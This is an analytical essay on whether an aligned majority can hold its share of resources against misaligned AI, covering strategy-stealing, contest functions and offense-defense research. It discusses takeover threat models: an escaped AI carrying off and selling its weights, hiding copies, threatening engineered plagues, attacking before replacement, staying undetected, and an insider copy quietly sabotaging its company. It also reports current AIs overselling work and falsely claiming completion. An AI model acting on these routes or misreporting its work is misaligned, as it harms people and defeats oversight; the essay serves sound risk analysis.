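If developers' failures are mostly independent and nobody gains a decisive lead, the world will start out divided between aligned and misaligned systems. Suppose the misaligned systems hold 1% of the world's resources, and people and aligned systems hold the rest. The misaligned share could stay at 1% or grow to nearly everything.

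*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the danger with two investment firms, one that doubles its money every year and one that triples it. In the long run the second firm has almost all the wealth, however little it started with. If it starts with 1%, it has more than half of the total by the end of the twelfth year. People will therefore keep their 99% only if they can gain influence about as fast as the misaligned systems do. The main reason to think they can is that a majority can copy whatever a minority does.

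### Copying the minority

Taylor proved a version of this in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, using the game described earlier, in which players divide a fixed total. Suppose 10 of 1,000 players are misaligned and the other 990 are aligned.

1. The majority finds out the minority's strategy, which may involve choosing actions at random.
2. It splits into 99 groups of ten, each the same size as the minority.
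3. Each group follows the minority's strategy independently of the others.
4. There are now 100 groups of equal size with the same strategy, and the rules treat all players alike. Each group therefore has the same expected share, *e*.
5. The shares add up to 1, so 100*e* = 1 and *e* is 1%. The 99 aligned groups together expect 99%.

The proof holds only if the total is fixed, so it does not cover a minority that can destroy resources or threaten to. The rules also have to be symmetric, meaning an action earns the same reward whoever takes it. The majority also has to know the minority's strategy and be able to carry it out.

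Taylor saw copying as a major problem, because the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation. If a misaligned AI mines the lithium under its own factory, the other 99 groups can't mine the same lithium. They would have to copy a more general rule, such as "mine whatever is valuable nearby", and it isn't obvious how to infer that rule from another agent's behaviour.

However, the majority does not need to know which resources will turn out to be valuable. If the minority guesses wrong, the groups that copy it do too, and each group's share stays equal to the minority's. The 99 groups also don't have to coordinate with one another. Each needs only as much internal coordination as the minority has. This matters because a small group may find it easier to keep secrets than a large one.

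The guarantee is less exact for smaller majorities. For any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least that fraction of the total. A coalition with 70% of the players can expect at least two-thirds, and one with 60% can expect at least half. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no stronger guarantee is possible.

For example, suppose five players have $2 each and choose red or blue. Everyone on the larger side then pays $1 to each person on the smaller side. Three of the players form a coalition, and the other two always choose one red and one blue. If the three all choose the same colour, they end up with $3 of the $10. If they split, they end up with $5, so a coalition that started with 60% of the money can keep at most 50%.

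A minority isn't guaranteed any share. In another of Taylor's games, the players who choose the same action as the majority divide everything among themselves. If the majority secretly agrees on one of 1,000 actions at random, an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Christiano's more ordinary example is working mainly with people who share one's values. A majority can copy a minority that does this, but a minority gains less from copying a majority because it has fewer people to work with.

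### A certain share or a chance of everything

Taylor's 99% is only an expected share, which is consistent with different outcomes. If each of the 100 groups keeps its 1% forever, people are certain to have 99%. If the contest instead continues until one group has everything, and each group has a 1% chance of winning, people have a 99% chance of everything and a 1% chance of nothing.

The expected aligned share is 99% whether or not the division of resources lasts. Taylor's proof does not show that the division will last, but it gives the odds if it doesn't.

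A certain 99% of the future and a 99% chance of all of it are equally good only for someone who doesn't mind risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) describes an AI that would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. A person with a similar attitude to the future would prefer the certain 99%, and might even accept a certain 95% to avoid the chance of losing everything.

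The misaligned AI's attitude to risk also matters, since it helps determine which kind of contest takes place. An AI that only wants to maximize its expected share of resources might risk its whole 1% on a slightly better than 1% chance of taking over. A risk-averse AI would often prefer a modest but reliable payment. This is one reason *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends training systems to be risk-averse about resources, because people could then pay a misaligned system not to rebel.

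### The strategy-stealing assumption

To apply Taylor's argument to the real world, Christiano relies on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, the premise that a similarly sized group of humans can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain long-run influence. The name comes from game theory and doesn't imply theft. Christiano pictures an aligned AI using whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and imitating each move.

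He restricts the assumption to flexible influence because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips can plan for paperclips from the start, while people need resources they can put to other uses later. If the AI's plan is to make money, an aligned AI can easily adapt it for people by making the same investments and putting the profits into a different bank account.

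Other strategies are harder to convert. In one of Christiano's examples, a parliament's obscure rules allow a manoeuvre that favours one set of values but no equivalent for another. People might have to replace the whole parliament to remove the advantage. An AI could also immediately spend its resources on making paperclips, which nobody else would want to copy. But *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that this would not increase the AI's power, so people would lose only what the AI already had.

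Christiano thinks the long-run outcome depends mostly on how much influence different preferences have. Present decisions could also change which outcomes are possible, for example by delaying the settlement of space until some resources are out of reach. He considers this effect small unless the decisions lead to extinction, because they otherwise shift the date of settlement by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years.

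Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption and lists eleven ways it could fail. He still treats it as a plausible default, since each failure identifies a problem that people might be able to fix. Many readers are more doubtful. In a poll attached to his post, 23 people gave the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on. Their median answer was 28%, and only four went above 50%. This was a small group of interested readers, but their answers show that the assumption is far from widely accepted.

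Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, suggested calling the strategy-stealing assumption a goal instead. People could then ask how hard it would be to make the assumption true, and whether they would get most of what they want if they succeeded. If either answer is discouraging, it might make more sense to seek a large lead over unaligned AI or an agreement among governments to prevent it. Christiano agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

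### Unequal ways to gain influence

In some of the eleven failures, a minority threatens people, exploits their physical fragility or takes reckless risks, damaging what it can't win. The rest can occur even if nobody attacks anyone, because some aims make it easier to gain influence than others do.

Christiano considers failed alignment the most important of these. Suppose engineers can build very capable AI systems, but every such system would try to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one would help anyone who wants paperclips. People who want something else could build them too, but those systems would also work toward paperclips. These people might own 99% of the world's chips and still have no trustworthy system that could use them as effectively. If aligned systems are possible but cost more to build or run, the disadvantage is smaller, though it can still grow over time.

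This also makes it harder to see how aligned systems would come to hold 99% of resources. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post, mostly worries about worlds where people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned systems anyway. He expects those systems to get most of the resources. He thinks a 99/1 split is more likely if AI improves gradually, alignment is mostly solved, and a few people build misaligned systems by accident or on purpose. In that case, he thinks people would probably keep at least 99% if they did not fight among themselves, and could do even better by working together to shut down the misaligned systems.

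Values can also drift between generations, and Christiano thinks this is how strategy-stealing has most clearly failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had little chance of making his descendants share them. The aligned share could stay at 99% as values changed, because aligned systems would serve whoever was alive. This drift is a loss for the nobleman if he wanted his own wishes to prevail, but not if he trusted later generations to be wiser.

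Christiano leans toward the second attitude and is roughly ten times less worried about this kind of drift than about others. He could easily have been born into the next generation himself, and its members may understand more than he does. In 2019 he also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional. He worries more about drift unlike anything in the past, such as changes in what people want after genetic engineering.

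Institutions are another possible source of unequal influence. If an effective company or agency is easier to build around a number such as quarterly sales than around something like the health of a community, organisations that pursue such numbers may outcompete others. At present, though, organisations keep little of the influence they gain. A company with 10,000 employees may be much smarter than any one of them, but most of its influence turns into wages and dividends, which people spend as they like. Christiano therefore worries less about institutions than about AI, but expects some of the same principles to help with both.

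Persuasion can favour one side as well. If an aligned AI's goal is to do whatever its user wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing the user's mind. The user could avoid this by refusing to talk to anyone, but few people would want to live that way. A paperclip maximizer with a fixed goal can't be redirected like this. Some aims are also easier to argue for than others, whatever their merits, and would attract more support while people still held much of the power. A paperclip maximizer could benefit from this only by hiding its goal or finding a surprisingly strong argument for making paperclips.

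Finally, misaligned AI systems may find it easier to work together. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden suggests this is partly because simpler goals are easier to coordinate around. Taylor's proof does not require the 99 groups to cooperate with one another, but it does require each of them to be as united as the minority. This condition fails if the minority consists of copies of one model and a typical human group is a country divided over an election.

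The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that copies of a model can organise themselves quickly. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to become better at reaching agreements that benefit everyone. Wei Dai answered that coordination could remain hard, especially across cosmic distances. This difficulty would slow down misaligned systems too, unless they could avoid most of the bargaining because their goals are simple.

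### People who spend most of what they have

People want many things besides influence over the distant future, including holidays, hospitals and time with their children. A paperclip maximizer may want nothing else. Suppose it invests all of its 1% in the future and people invest a tenth of their 99%, or 9.9% of the world's resources. The AI then has

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

of everything that anyone has invested. If both sides earn the same returns from then on, people get about 91% of the long-run future, although they started with 99%.

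| Part of their resources that people invest | AI's share of all investment |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| A tenth | 9% |
| A hundredth | 50% |

Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic logic of strategy-stealing. After the AI has gone from 1% to 9%, the people who do care about the long run can copy its strategy and keep their 91%. Wei Dai thought this too glib, because if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, they could lose much of what they value even from a one-time loss.

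He also questioned whether it would happen only once, because people often fail to stick to their plans. If each generation spent half of what the previous one set aside, the AI's share would rise from 9% to 17% after one generation and to more than 60% after four, even if the AI didn't change its behaviour.

Christiano thought the list should also include the possibility that people might give resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This is much worse than spending them. In the example, if people gave the AI a tenth of what they own and invested another tenth for themselves, the AI would have 10.9 to their 9.9, a majority of the investment.

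### An AI that inherits its user's mistakes

Christiano hopes to build AI that is *corrigible*, which roughly means that it keeps its users informed and in control and lets them correct it. Wei Dai's main objection is that there is a basic tension between corrigibility and long-term success. Users make many mistakes about how to reach their goals, and an AI that defers to them will make the same mistakes. A misaligned AI doesn't have this handicap and can exploit those mistakes.

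One such mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which makes it impossible to copy. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. He might see that his opponent was getting better positions, but he would not know what to do about it. His only remedy would be to let his own AI choose every move, with winning as its sole goal.

Christiano replied that an AI can defer to its users without taking business advice from them. He had in mind an instruction closer to "make me money, and then make sure that I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". The AI would use everything it knew about how to gain influence, including whatever a misaligned AI might discover. If users expected other systems' resources to be more useful than their own, an AI that served them would go after those resources too. Even an AI that understood nothing else about its users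 should at least be able to look for a strategy that is useful for many different long-term goals.

Wei Dai suspected that this reply relied on two meanings of "what the user wants". Christiano seemed to mean narrow wishes, such as an appointment on Tuesday, when arguing that such an AI would be safe, but much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that he meant what users would want after reflection. He agreed that an AI trained only to learn narrow wishes probably couldn't compete. The system he had in mind would learn from an even smarter AI, not only from what an unaided person could explain. He also conceded that he had used the terms inconsistently in an earlier post.

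They did not reach agreement, but the discussion distinguished between a user's ability to understand why a plan is good and the ability to evaluate it with the help of other AI systems, perhaps without ever grasping all of it. Wei Dai's objection is very strong if people have to understand every plan, because they will have to reject plans that are too subtle for them. If they only have to evaluate plans, an aligned AI could use strategies beyond human understanding, but people would depend on the systems that helped them judge.

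The chess example also makes the problem look easier than it is, because the rules of chess define winning, so a player can safely leave every move to a program. Nobody has a similar definition of a good future, so people would have to let an AI make the decisions and still be able to change its goal.

### What technical work would have to deliver

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* distinguishes two reasons people can fail to copy an AI's strategy. They may not know what it is, or they may be unable to carry it out. For example, a hedge fund may keep its methods secret. If a competitor learns that the fund trains a machine-learning model on old prices, the competitor still can't use that knowledge without engineers who can build one. But more detailed knowledge can make up for a lack of skill, since a competitor with the fund's exact code and data could run the same program without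 understanding it.

This gives researchers a reason to study *interpretability*, the effort to understand what happens inside an AI system. If people could read a misaligned system's strategy in enough detail, they could use it for their own purposes. They would also need aligned systems that are roughly as good at gaining influence as misaligned ones. By default, training might produce systems that are better at convincing people they did a job than at doing it. Alignment research would have to close that gap. If it succeeded, some people would still build harmful systems, but those systems would have no advantage that let them outgrow the rest.

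Even a world without any misaligned rivals could have a related problem. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, asks whether a single AI system, or the procedure used to train it, is equally good at pursuing all the goals people might give it. He measures this in bits. Suppose a system does as well as someone who picks a plan at random from the best fraction *q* of all possible plans, where simple plans count for more than complicated ones. Its *optimisation power* for that goal is

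−log₂ *q*

A system has 10 bits of optimisation power for a goal if it does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 plans, and 3 bits if it only does as well as a random pick from the best eighth. A training procedure is compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of this number across goals is small. A system with 10 bits for making money and 3 for improving the world has a standard deviation of 3.5. A system with 6 and 7 bits has a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is far more compatible, even though it is worse at making money.

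Hubinger's example is an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other aims, he may give it a great deal of power to raise profits without noticing that those aims will suffer in the long run. Even if he noticed, he might feel forced to do it because rival companies would be using similar systems. The AI is aligned by Christiano's definition, so every resource it steers counts towards the aligned share. But nearly all the resources could still end up serving the easily measured goals.

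Current systems give some reason to take this seriously. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that they often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This is one researcher's experience, not a measurement across many goals, but it is roughly what one would expect if training rewards work that looks good and people struggle to check the harder tasks. A company that relied on such systems could get reliable help with its accounts but a convincing, unreliable report on the safety of its products.

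## Can a misaligned minority undo an aligned majority?

The copying argument applies to a minority that tries to outgrow everyone else. A minority might instead attack, and copying an attack is little help to people already dead or defeated. If a minority with 1% of the world's resources can take only about 1% of the future from people, the aligned share is a good guide to the outcome. If that minority can ruin everything, a world with a 99% aligned share could still be in great danger.

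### Three ways to add up successes

Economists have a similar problem with public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules for combining what individuals contribute:

- **Summation:** the community gets the total. If ten people give money to a park, the park gets all of it.
- **Weakest link:** the community gets only the smallest contribution. If each farmer on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods.
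- **Best shot:** the community gets only the largest contribution. If several laboratories look for a cure, one success is enough for every patient.

Suppose five AI developers hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of the world's AI compute, and one of them builds a misaligned system. The table shows the share of the future that still goes to people under each rule. The last row is a variant of best shot in which the developer with the most compute ends up in charge, whether or not its system is aligned.

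| Rule | A 10% developer fails | The 40% developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 90% | 60% |
| Weakest link: any failure ruins everything | 0% | 0% |
| Best shot: any success protects everyone | 100% | 100% |
| The largest developer decides | 100% | 0% |

A funder trying to reduce the danger would help different developers under different rules. Under summation, cutting the 40% developer's chance of failure by one percentage point is worth four times as much as doing the same for a 10% developer. The funder should therefore start with the largest developer, unless the same reduction at a small one costs less than a quarter as much. If the largest developer alone determines the outcome, helping the others doesn't reduce the danger.

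Under the weakest-link rule, the funder should help whichever developer is most likely to fail, however small it is. Suppose four developers each have a 90% chance of success, the fifth has a 50% chance, and their results are independent. The chance that all five succeed is about 33%. Increasing the fifth developer's chance by ten percentage points raises this to 39%, while doing the same for one of the others raises it only to 36%. A regulator could reasonably exempt small developers from safety rules under summation, but doing so would be a serious mistake under the weakest-link rule.

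In the best-shot case, where one aligned system can protect everyone, the funder should instead concentrate on the developer that is already most likely to succeed.

The rules also change how hard developers try. Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good less under weakest link than under summation, and more under best shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments with all three rules that strongly confirmed these predictions. A developer that expects someone else's safe system to protect the world has an excuse to spend less on safety. If any developer's failure would ruin everyone, each has a strong reason to be careful, but a developer that doesn't believe in the danger won't feel that pressure.

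AI may fall between the summation and weakest-link rules. In a correction to his 1983 paper, Hirshleifer described intermediate cases, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. If AI is such a case, a developer that fails at alignment would do more damage than its size suggests, but would not ruin everything. How much more damage it does depends on what a misaligned system can do with each unit of its resources.

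### A formula for contests

Economists who study wars, lawsuits and election campaigns often use a *contest function*, which turns the resources on each side into a result. If aligned systems and people commit resources *A*, misaligned systems commit *U*, and each misaligned unit is worth *e* aligned units, the aligned side's result is

*A* / (*A* + *eU*)

If people hold 99 units of resources and an attacker holds 1, people get 99% if the attacker's advantage, *e*, is 1, about 91% if it is 10 and about 50% if it is 100. The attacker therefore needs an advantage of about a hundred to one to have even odds.

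*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) explains that the result can be read as either a share of the prize or the probability of winning all of it. Taylor's 99% can be read in the same two ways.

The formula allows either attackers or defenders to have the advantage. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, use a version with unequal sides and note that the defender usually, though not always, has the advantage. When the defender does, *e* is below 1 and people get more than 99%. But economists have rarely tested such functions on real wars, and the battle records that Jia and Skaperdas discuss end in 1989. Nobody has measured *e* for a conflict with AI.

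A second number, *m*, describes how decisive superior force is. The formula becomes

*A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + (*eU*)ᵐ)

| Attacker's advantage *e* | People's result if *m* = 1 | People's result if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 50% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1% |

A more decisive contest helps whichever side has more effective force. As *m* grows without limit, that side becomes certain to win, and the outcome is all or nothing. People would then be completely safe against an attacker with an advantage of 98 to 1 but lose everything to one with an advantage of 100 to 1.

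The resources in the formula are those each side commits to the conflict. As with investment, people may hold back more than a misaligned AI does. If they put only a tenth of their resources into defence, a tenfold advantage for the attacker is enough to bring them down to about 50%. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that poorer contenders often gain ground because they have more to win by fighting and so fight harder. The richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough.

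A single contest may also not decide the final outcome. Suppose *e* is 10, *m* is 1, each contest divides the resources, and both sides commit everything they hold to each round. People's share falls from 99% to 91% after the first round, 50% after the second and 9% after the third. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, likewise expects one side to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low, because success makes further success easier.

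If the result is instead a chance of winning everything, people might defeat one misaligned system and then face another built in the meantime. With a 91% chance of winning each time, they have less than an even chance of surviving eight contests. A high aligned share may therefore be reassuring for a few years but much less so for a century, unless each victory makes the next attack harder.

Hirshleifer (1989) thinks this version of the formula fits open battlefields where both sides are well informed. Where there are places to hide and information is poor, he prefers a version based on the difference between the two sides' resources, in which the loser usually keeps something. Copies of an AI hidden on scattered computers are closer to that second case. A large majority might eliminate nearly all of them but never be sure it had found the last one.

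### Fragile people, threats and reckless bets

Christiano gives several reasons why *e* might be large. The first is that people are physically fragile. An aligned AI has to keep its principals alive, both because they want to live and because they still have to work out what they want and tell the AI. An AI whose only goal is paperclips doesn't need to keep anyone alive, so it can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on.

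Machines might be vulnerable too, since they need power stations, chip factories and repair crews. Christiano leaves open whether these are easier or harder to destroy than the things that keep people alive. He also considers putting people into storage and reviving them after the danger has passed. He thinks this could work and would almost certainly not be necessary, though most people would hate to live in a world that required it.

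A threat can be profitable even if nobody carries it out. In Christiano's example, agents who hold 1% of the world's influence threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this, since it already owns almost everything that the threat would destroy. If the majority refuses, and the minority carries out its threat with probability *q*, the majority keeps 99(1 − *q*)% of the world on average, compared with 50% if it gives in. Refusing is better on average if *q* is below about 49%.

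But the minority would also destroy its own 1%, so a threat from an AI that wants paperclips is credible only if the AI has committed itself to carrying it out. Giving in may invite another threat. Christiano has no firm view on how serious the problem is, but can imagine it being a big one.

Reckless agents may endanger everyone without threatening anyone, by using methods that others consider too dangerous. Suppose a risky technology would double a misaligned AI's share from 1% to 2% but has a 5% chance of killing everyone and destroying the AI too. On average the AI ends up with 1.9%, so the gamble looks good to an AI that cares only about its expected share. People's expected share falls from 99% to about 93%. If 99 human groups copied the gamble and the risks were independent, the chance that anyone survived all 100 gambles would be 0.6%.

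Christiano still thinks recklessness is a fairly small problem, because causing extinction by accident seems much harder than causing it on purpose. Few people are trying to kill everyone, but he doubts that they are rare enough to make accidents the bigger danger. He adds that this depends on the technology and that he could be wrong. In the comments, Wei Dai points out that some people do want to end all life, for example to eliminate suffering, and might build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agrees that people who want a barren universe have an advantage over an AI that wants to use the world's resources, because they don't have to win or hold on to anything.

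### One lost field

An attacker can also choose where to attack. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Otto Barten and Sammy Martin argue that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one field that is sufficient for a takeover. Good protection against hacking, for example, does not protect people from a plague. The weakest-link rule therefore applies across fields, even if any one of several layers of protection within each field can stop an attack.

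Suppose there are five such fields, each protected by a single layer with a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all five hold is only 59%. If each field gets a second, independent layer that is equally good, each field's chance of holding rises to 99%, and the chance that all five hold rises to 95%. Extra layers are very useful, but only if every field has them.

Barten and Martin also think that the law handicaps defenders. A rogue AI could steal money, break into computers and deceive people into helping it. A defensive AI works for a company or government that must obey the law, and police usually can't act until somebody commits a crime in their jurisdiction. The rogue system's owner may also refuse to switch it off, because they don't think it is dangerous or because they want it to take over. But defenders have open access to money, staff, public trust and help from the authorities.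 Barten and Martin don't claim to know which side's advantages are greater.

In one fictional example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests and then hides copies of itself in other companies' systems. Security software detects unusual traffic, a separate monitor flags the AI's excessive compute use, and people isolate it in time. The example shows how a majority might recover after its first layer of defence fails, but an invented case is not evidence that defence works.

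Seth Herd, another writer on AI risk, comments that defences of this kind could work against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that can invent entirely new strategies. He thinks they would buy months or years. The biggest risk in his view is nuclear weapons, and for how to defend them he points to Steven Byrnes's 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*

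### What a majority can do without copying

Christiano's own reply to the problems of threats and recklessness is that a large majority can stop the minority instead of copying it. If a company starts a reckless experiment, its neighbours can send the police rather than run the same experiment to keep up.

Preparation before a conflict can also reduce *e*. Barten and Martin mention better surveillance for new diseases, faster vaccine design, tighter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and software mathematically proved free of certain faults. Many of these measures would be worth having even if no AI ever went rogue. They also don't require anyone to know which system is misaligned.

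*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that humanity currently has all the power, so it can lose that power only by making a mistake or choosing to give it up. The majority's task is harder than this suggests, because the mistake might be to trust a system that has passed every available test.

The need to stay hidden limits what a small minority can do. An AI that openly bought chips and hired people for an attack would alert everyone else. If it can use only a tenth of its resources without being noticed, an advantage of 100 to 1 gives people about 91% instead of 50%. This tenfold reduction is the same as the one people face if they commit only a tenth of their resources to defence.

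However, an AI may not wait until it is strong. Barten and Martin argue that an AI might attack at once if it expects its developers to replace it soon, even with a poor chance of success, because waiting would leave it with none. Early attacks would be easier to defeat and would warn people about the danger. An AI that can stay useful and trusted for years is worse for the majority, since people might keep giving it more resources.

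Stopping a minority also requires the majority to act together. In the worst case, each government in the majority waits for another to pay for the defence, as people tend to do with best-shot goods, or suspects that the rogue system belongs to a rival. Only 20 of the 99 units in the formula might then be used in the defence. With an attacker's advantage of 10, the result would be 67% rather than 91%.

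### Would an escaped system stay small?

So far the minority has held 1% of resources. A single escaped AI has no bank account or factory, but Mark Xu and Carl Shulman (2021) argue in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* that it would start with more resources than this suggests.

They imagine that a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to train an AI called Alice, which then copies itself onto the internet. In the usual story, Alice outgrows Alpha because it avoids the *alignment tax*, the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. But Alpha might start with a hundred to a million times Alice's resources, so the tax would have to be very large for Alice to catch up.

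Xu and Shulman compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if the employee's wealth doubled every year relative to the fund's, the employee would need about 13 years to catch up. A commenter, Hoagy, notes that this is extremely fast growth for an investor. If the fund earned 5% a year and the employee earned 10%, catching up would take nearly two centuries.

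But the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies, which other funds would pay for. Counting that knowledge, Xu and Shulman think the employee may carry away closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. Alice is in a similar position because it consists of its *weights*, the numbers that training produced, which are the most valuable thing Alpha has.

Alice could sell the weights to a competitor, Beta. Xu and Shulman estimate the price in three steps:

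1. A monopoly on Alice's services is worth between one and three times the cost of training, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion.
2. Competition between Alpha and Beta cuts the available profits by half.
3. Beta gets between 10% and 50% of the market.

The weights are then worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to Beta. Xu and Shulman give $1.5 trillion as the upper figure, but that would require leaving out one of the two halvings.

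The price matters more if AI comes to produce most of the world's output. Investors who expect this will put much of the world's wealth into building AI, so the market for systems like Alice will be a large part of the world economy. Xu and Shulman conclude that an escaped system could take a small to moderate fraction of the world's wealth with it. If its weights gave it influence equal to 5% of the world's resources, a tenfold advantage would reduce people's result to about 66%.

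The price may be too high, though. Ben Pace objected that two sellers of nearly the same product can undercut each other until they barely cover their costs, so competition could destroy far more than half of the profits. Xu replied that he was unsure how this works out in practice, and that running another copy of a program costs very little. The stolen weights are also worth less because Alpha can still use its own copy. Beta would also have to trust a product that had just betrayed Alpha, although a company that was badly behind might take the risk.

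Other commenters think the argument makes Alice look too weak. Donald Hobson doubts that counting resources is useful at all, since someone can steal money or sabotage a company, and weapons are no protection if an AI can persuade the officers who control them to use them on its behalf. Kokotajlo agrees and compares Alice with the conquistadors Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, who defeated far larger populations with small forces. He adds that the copy of Alice still working inside Alpha might refuse to help or quietly undermine the company's plans, in which case Alpha could not use its trillion-dollar system against the escaped copy.

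In terms of the contest function, Xu and Shulman argue that *U* is larger than it looks, while Hobson and Kokotajlo argue the same about *e*. Kokotajlo's point about the copy inside Alpha also implies a smaller *A*. His historical comparison is weaker evidence, since he chose three famous successes. He sees their closeness in time and place as a sign that they weren't just lucky, but the conquistadors' circumstances have little in common with those of an escaped AI.

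### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests how AI might change *e*, mostly for computer security. Security researchers usually speak of the *offense-defense balance*, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines as how much each side has to invest to win. This is close to what *e* means. But according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), people also use the phrase for how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do, or how easily a weak country can threaten a strong one. AI could reduce what attackers have to invest without making their attacks more destructive, so two researchers can disagree about the balance because they are measuring different things.

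One long-standing argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many organisations struggle with even basic security, so better defensive tools may exist for a long time before most people use them. An attack that takes minutes could also succeed before anyone responds. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites other recent work predicting that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders, and argues that current defensive tools can find flaws but struggle to predict which ones attackers will use.

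Direct tests are less one-sided. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests between AI agents attacking and defending computer systems. The defenders fixed 54.3% of the weaknesses, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the system running and prevented every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as a balance between the two sides, but a real advantage could easily go unnoticed in only 23 contests. Both sides also used the same kind of agent, whereas a real attacker may face an organisation that has no such defender.

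At the other extreme, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites an estimate that an attack can cost a thousandth as much as the defence. The estimate is about people who use AI to flood security teams with convincing but false bug reports, which experts then spend hours or days checking. Applied here, that ratio would make *e* 1,000, and a 1% minority would reduce people's result to 9%. But wasting experts' time is very far from taking over the world, and the paper also considers it possible that defensive AI will restore the balance in the long run.

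*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that Andrew Lohn (2025) expects AI to lead to more products, and more complex ones, that somebody has to defend. AI could also help engineers design products with fewer weaknesses. The first effect would raise *e* and the second would lower it, possibly at different times, since old software stays in use for years after better software appears.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre holds that defenders can succeed if they adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do, and that AI could then improve security overall, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity* also warns that a supplier or foreign government can cut off access to the best systems. A hospital without access to a leading model is not protected by the fact that most such models are aligned.

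Biology looks worse for defenders than computer security does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Barten and Martin also think biology strongly favours attackers and computer security moderately favours them, although they call their ratings speculative and wrote parts of their post with AI help. If these judgments are right, evidence that attack and defence are balanced in computer security is only mildly reassuring, because a minority that wanted to destroy people could use biology instead.

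## Does the aligned share hold as AI systems build their successors?

A misaligned minority can end up with most of the world's resources without attacking anyone, just by growing faster than everyone else. AI systems already help build new AI systems, so a slight difference between aligned and misaligned systems could widen with every generation.

### Small differences in growth

Let *d* be the yearly growth rate of misaligned resources minus that of aligned resources, both compounded continuously. After *t* years, the ratio of misaligned to aligned resources is its starting value multiplied by

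e^(*dt*)

A ratio that starts at 1% reaches parity after about 4.6/*d* years, because e^4.6 is roughly 100. That is 92 years if *d* is 0.05 and 4.6 years if *d* is 1. For the two investment firms described earlier, one of which doubles its money every year while the other triples it, *d* is about 0.41.

The time to parity depends only weakly on the starting share. A minority that starts at 0.01% instead of 1% takes only twice as long. If *d* is 1, a police operation that destroys 99% of misaligned resources delays parity by 4.6 years. Halving *d* would delay it by the same amount.

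One possible source of *d* is the alignment tax. Suppose misaligned systems reinvest everything they produce and grow at a rate *g*, while aligned systems lose a fraction *τ* of their output to monitoring and refused jobs. Aligned resources then grow at *g*(1 − *τ*), so

*d* = *τg*

With a tax of 10% and growth of 3% a year, parity is about 1,500 years away, and growth may well stop before then. If AI raises *g* to 1, misaligned resources nearly triple every year and the same tax leads to parity in 46 years. A tax that is harmless at today's growth rate could therefore decide the outcome if growth becomes much faster.

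The effect is far smaller if the tax applies only once. If safety tests delay an aligned system by six months and it then performs as well as any other, misaligned resources gain an extra half-year of growth. With *g* at 1, the ratio rises from 1% to 1.65% and stays there. But if every new generation needs another six months of tests, the ratio keeps rising.

The difference *d* can also be negative, in which case the misaligned share shrinks. For example, banks might refuse accounts to systems that nobody can audit, and customers might avoid those systems.

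### Does selection favour uncooperative systems?

There is a general argument for expecting *d* to be positive. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution will shape AI systems much as it shapes animals, because it needs only three conditions and none of them involves genes:

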